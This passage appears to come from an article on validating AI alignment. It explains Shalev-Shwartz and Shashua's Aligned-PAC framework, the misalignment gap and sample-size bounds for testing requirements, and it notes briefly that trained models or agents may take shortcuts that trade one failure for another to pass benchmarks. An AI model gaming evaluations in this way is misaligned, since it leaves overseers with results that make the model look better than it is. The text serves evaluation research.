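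Held-out domains must also differ in kind from the optimised ones. Another set of harmful requests would not expose method B, for example. Chen and colleagues' Petri audits differed from the benchmarks in format but still looked for the same failure the agents were trying to fix. To catch a trade, a developer needs a test on which the suspected shortcut would score badly.

### Requirements drawn from a population

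*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) turns this kind of check into a mathematical framework called *Aligned-PAC learning*. PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", is a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to do well on new ones. Aligned-PAC also addresses how well a model will do on requirements it hasn't encountered.

Each requirement has three parts: a loss function that measures error, a distribution of examples to test on, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. The requirements come from a population 𝒯. The basic goal is to choose a model h that minimises the share of requirements it violates:

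P(average loss of h on the requirement > τ), for a requirement drawn at random from 𝒯

Once a model meets the threshold for one requirement, doing better on it brings no further benefit and can't make up for a failure on another. For example, when a self-driving car is trained to imitate human drivers, separate thresholds prevent slightly better predictions on wide, empty roads from outweighing worse reactions to rare hazards, as they could under an average loss.

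To measure how far success extends beyond the training requirements, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a smoother score. If r is the model's average loss on a requirement, its violation is (r − τ)² when r is above τ and zero otherwise. The risk R is the average violation, and the *misalignment gap* is

G(h) = R(h; all requirements in 𝒯) − R(h; training requirements)

A large positive gap means the training results make the model look better than it is. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements.

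### How many requirements a validation needs

Their first validation theorem says how much testing is enough to estimate the gap within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. All losses and thresholds must lie between 0 and 1. The evaluator draws N fresh requirements from the population and N from the training set, and tests k new examples on each, where

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

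Estimating the difference between the two risks to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 3,506 fresh requirements and as many draws from the training requirements, with ten examples each, or 70,120 examples in all. For each risk, averaging over 3,506 requirements leaves an error of at most 0.025 from the choice of requirements, and testing each requirement on ten examples adds at most 0.025 of bias. The total error is therefore at most 0.05 for each risk and 0.1 for the difference.

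An error of 0.1 is large for squared violations, because a model that missed every threshold by 0.3 would have a risk of only 0.09. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements with 100 examples each.

Real suites are much smaller. Chen and colleagues used at most five benchmarks to score any one failure. Even if those five were a random sample and the evaluator measured each one perfectly, a model that violates one requirement in ten would pass all five 59% of the time.

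The number of requirements the theorem gives is sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. For an error of 0.04, the formula gives 21,911 fresh requirements, while the lower bound that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove rules out only numbers below ten. The number needed for a given population could lie anywhere in between, and it is smaller if violations vary little. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe an estimator that needs fewer examples when the permitted error is very small. At an error of 0.1, however, the constants in their proof give about four million examples, far more than the simple method needs.

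A test that needs fewer examples accepts a model only if it passes every requirement in a random sample. With 60 requirements and 35 examples each (2,100 in total), a model that misses more than 10% of all requirements by over 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. But the test can reject good models, because a model whose true loss on a requirement exactly equals the threshold will fail that requirement about half the time.

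These guarantees hold only for a model that the developer fixed before the sample was drawn. If a developer submits up to 20 models to the same sample, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first pass, a Bonferroni correction keeps the total risk at 5%, but the sample must contain 120 requirements instead of 60. If the developer sees which requirements failed and trains on them, the calculation no longer applies and the developer needs a fresh sample.

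Independent sampling from the right population seems to be the hardest assumption to satisfy. Benchmark designers don't draw their tests at random from everything users care about. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements, but note that it may share blind spots with the model under test. They also warn that many near-duplicate requirements may still leave important aspects of the task unspecified. A requirement that the agent never generates is a domain left out of the score, and the probability that it generates each of the other requirements is that requirement's weight.

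### One violation for another

Thresholds prevent success on one requirement from making up for failure on another, but if the model with the smallest share of violations wins, a model can still gain by fixing more violations than it creates. Suppose the invented example has four equally likely requirements: a score of at least 0.65 in each safety domain and at least 0.85 on harmless requests. A meets all four, B violates one, the baseline violates three and C violates all four. If A weren't available, B would win because it fixes the baseline's three violations and creates one. B would win even if it refused every harmless request, since that would still count as a single violation.

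The squared score accounts for the size of each violation. It gives the baseline a risk of 0.002 and B a risk of 0.04, so the baseline scores better. But the squared score is still an average, so enough small repairs can offset a large new violation.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a method that repeatedly trains a model, giving more weight to the requirements it violates. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random for each use. They prove that this mixture can meet every training requirement on average across its models, assuming that some single model could meet them all by some margin and that each round of training succeeds. One model may still violate a requirement badly if the others do well enough on it.

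A rule that accepts only models with no violations prevents these exchanges between requirements. In the invented example, it accepts A but can't rank B, C and the baseline against each other, because all three fail.
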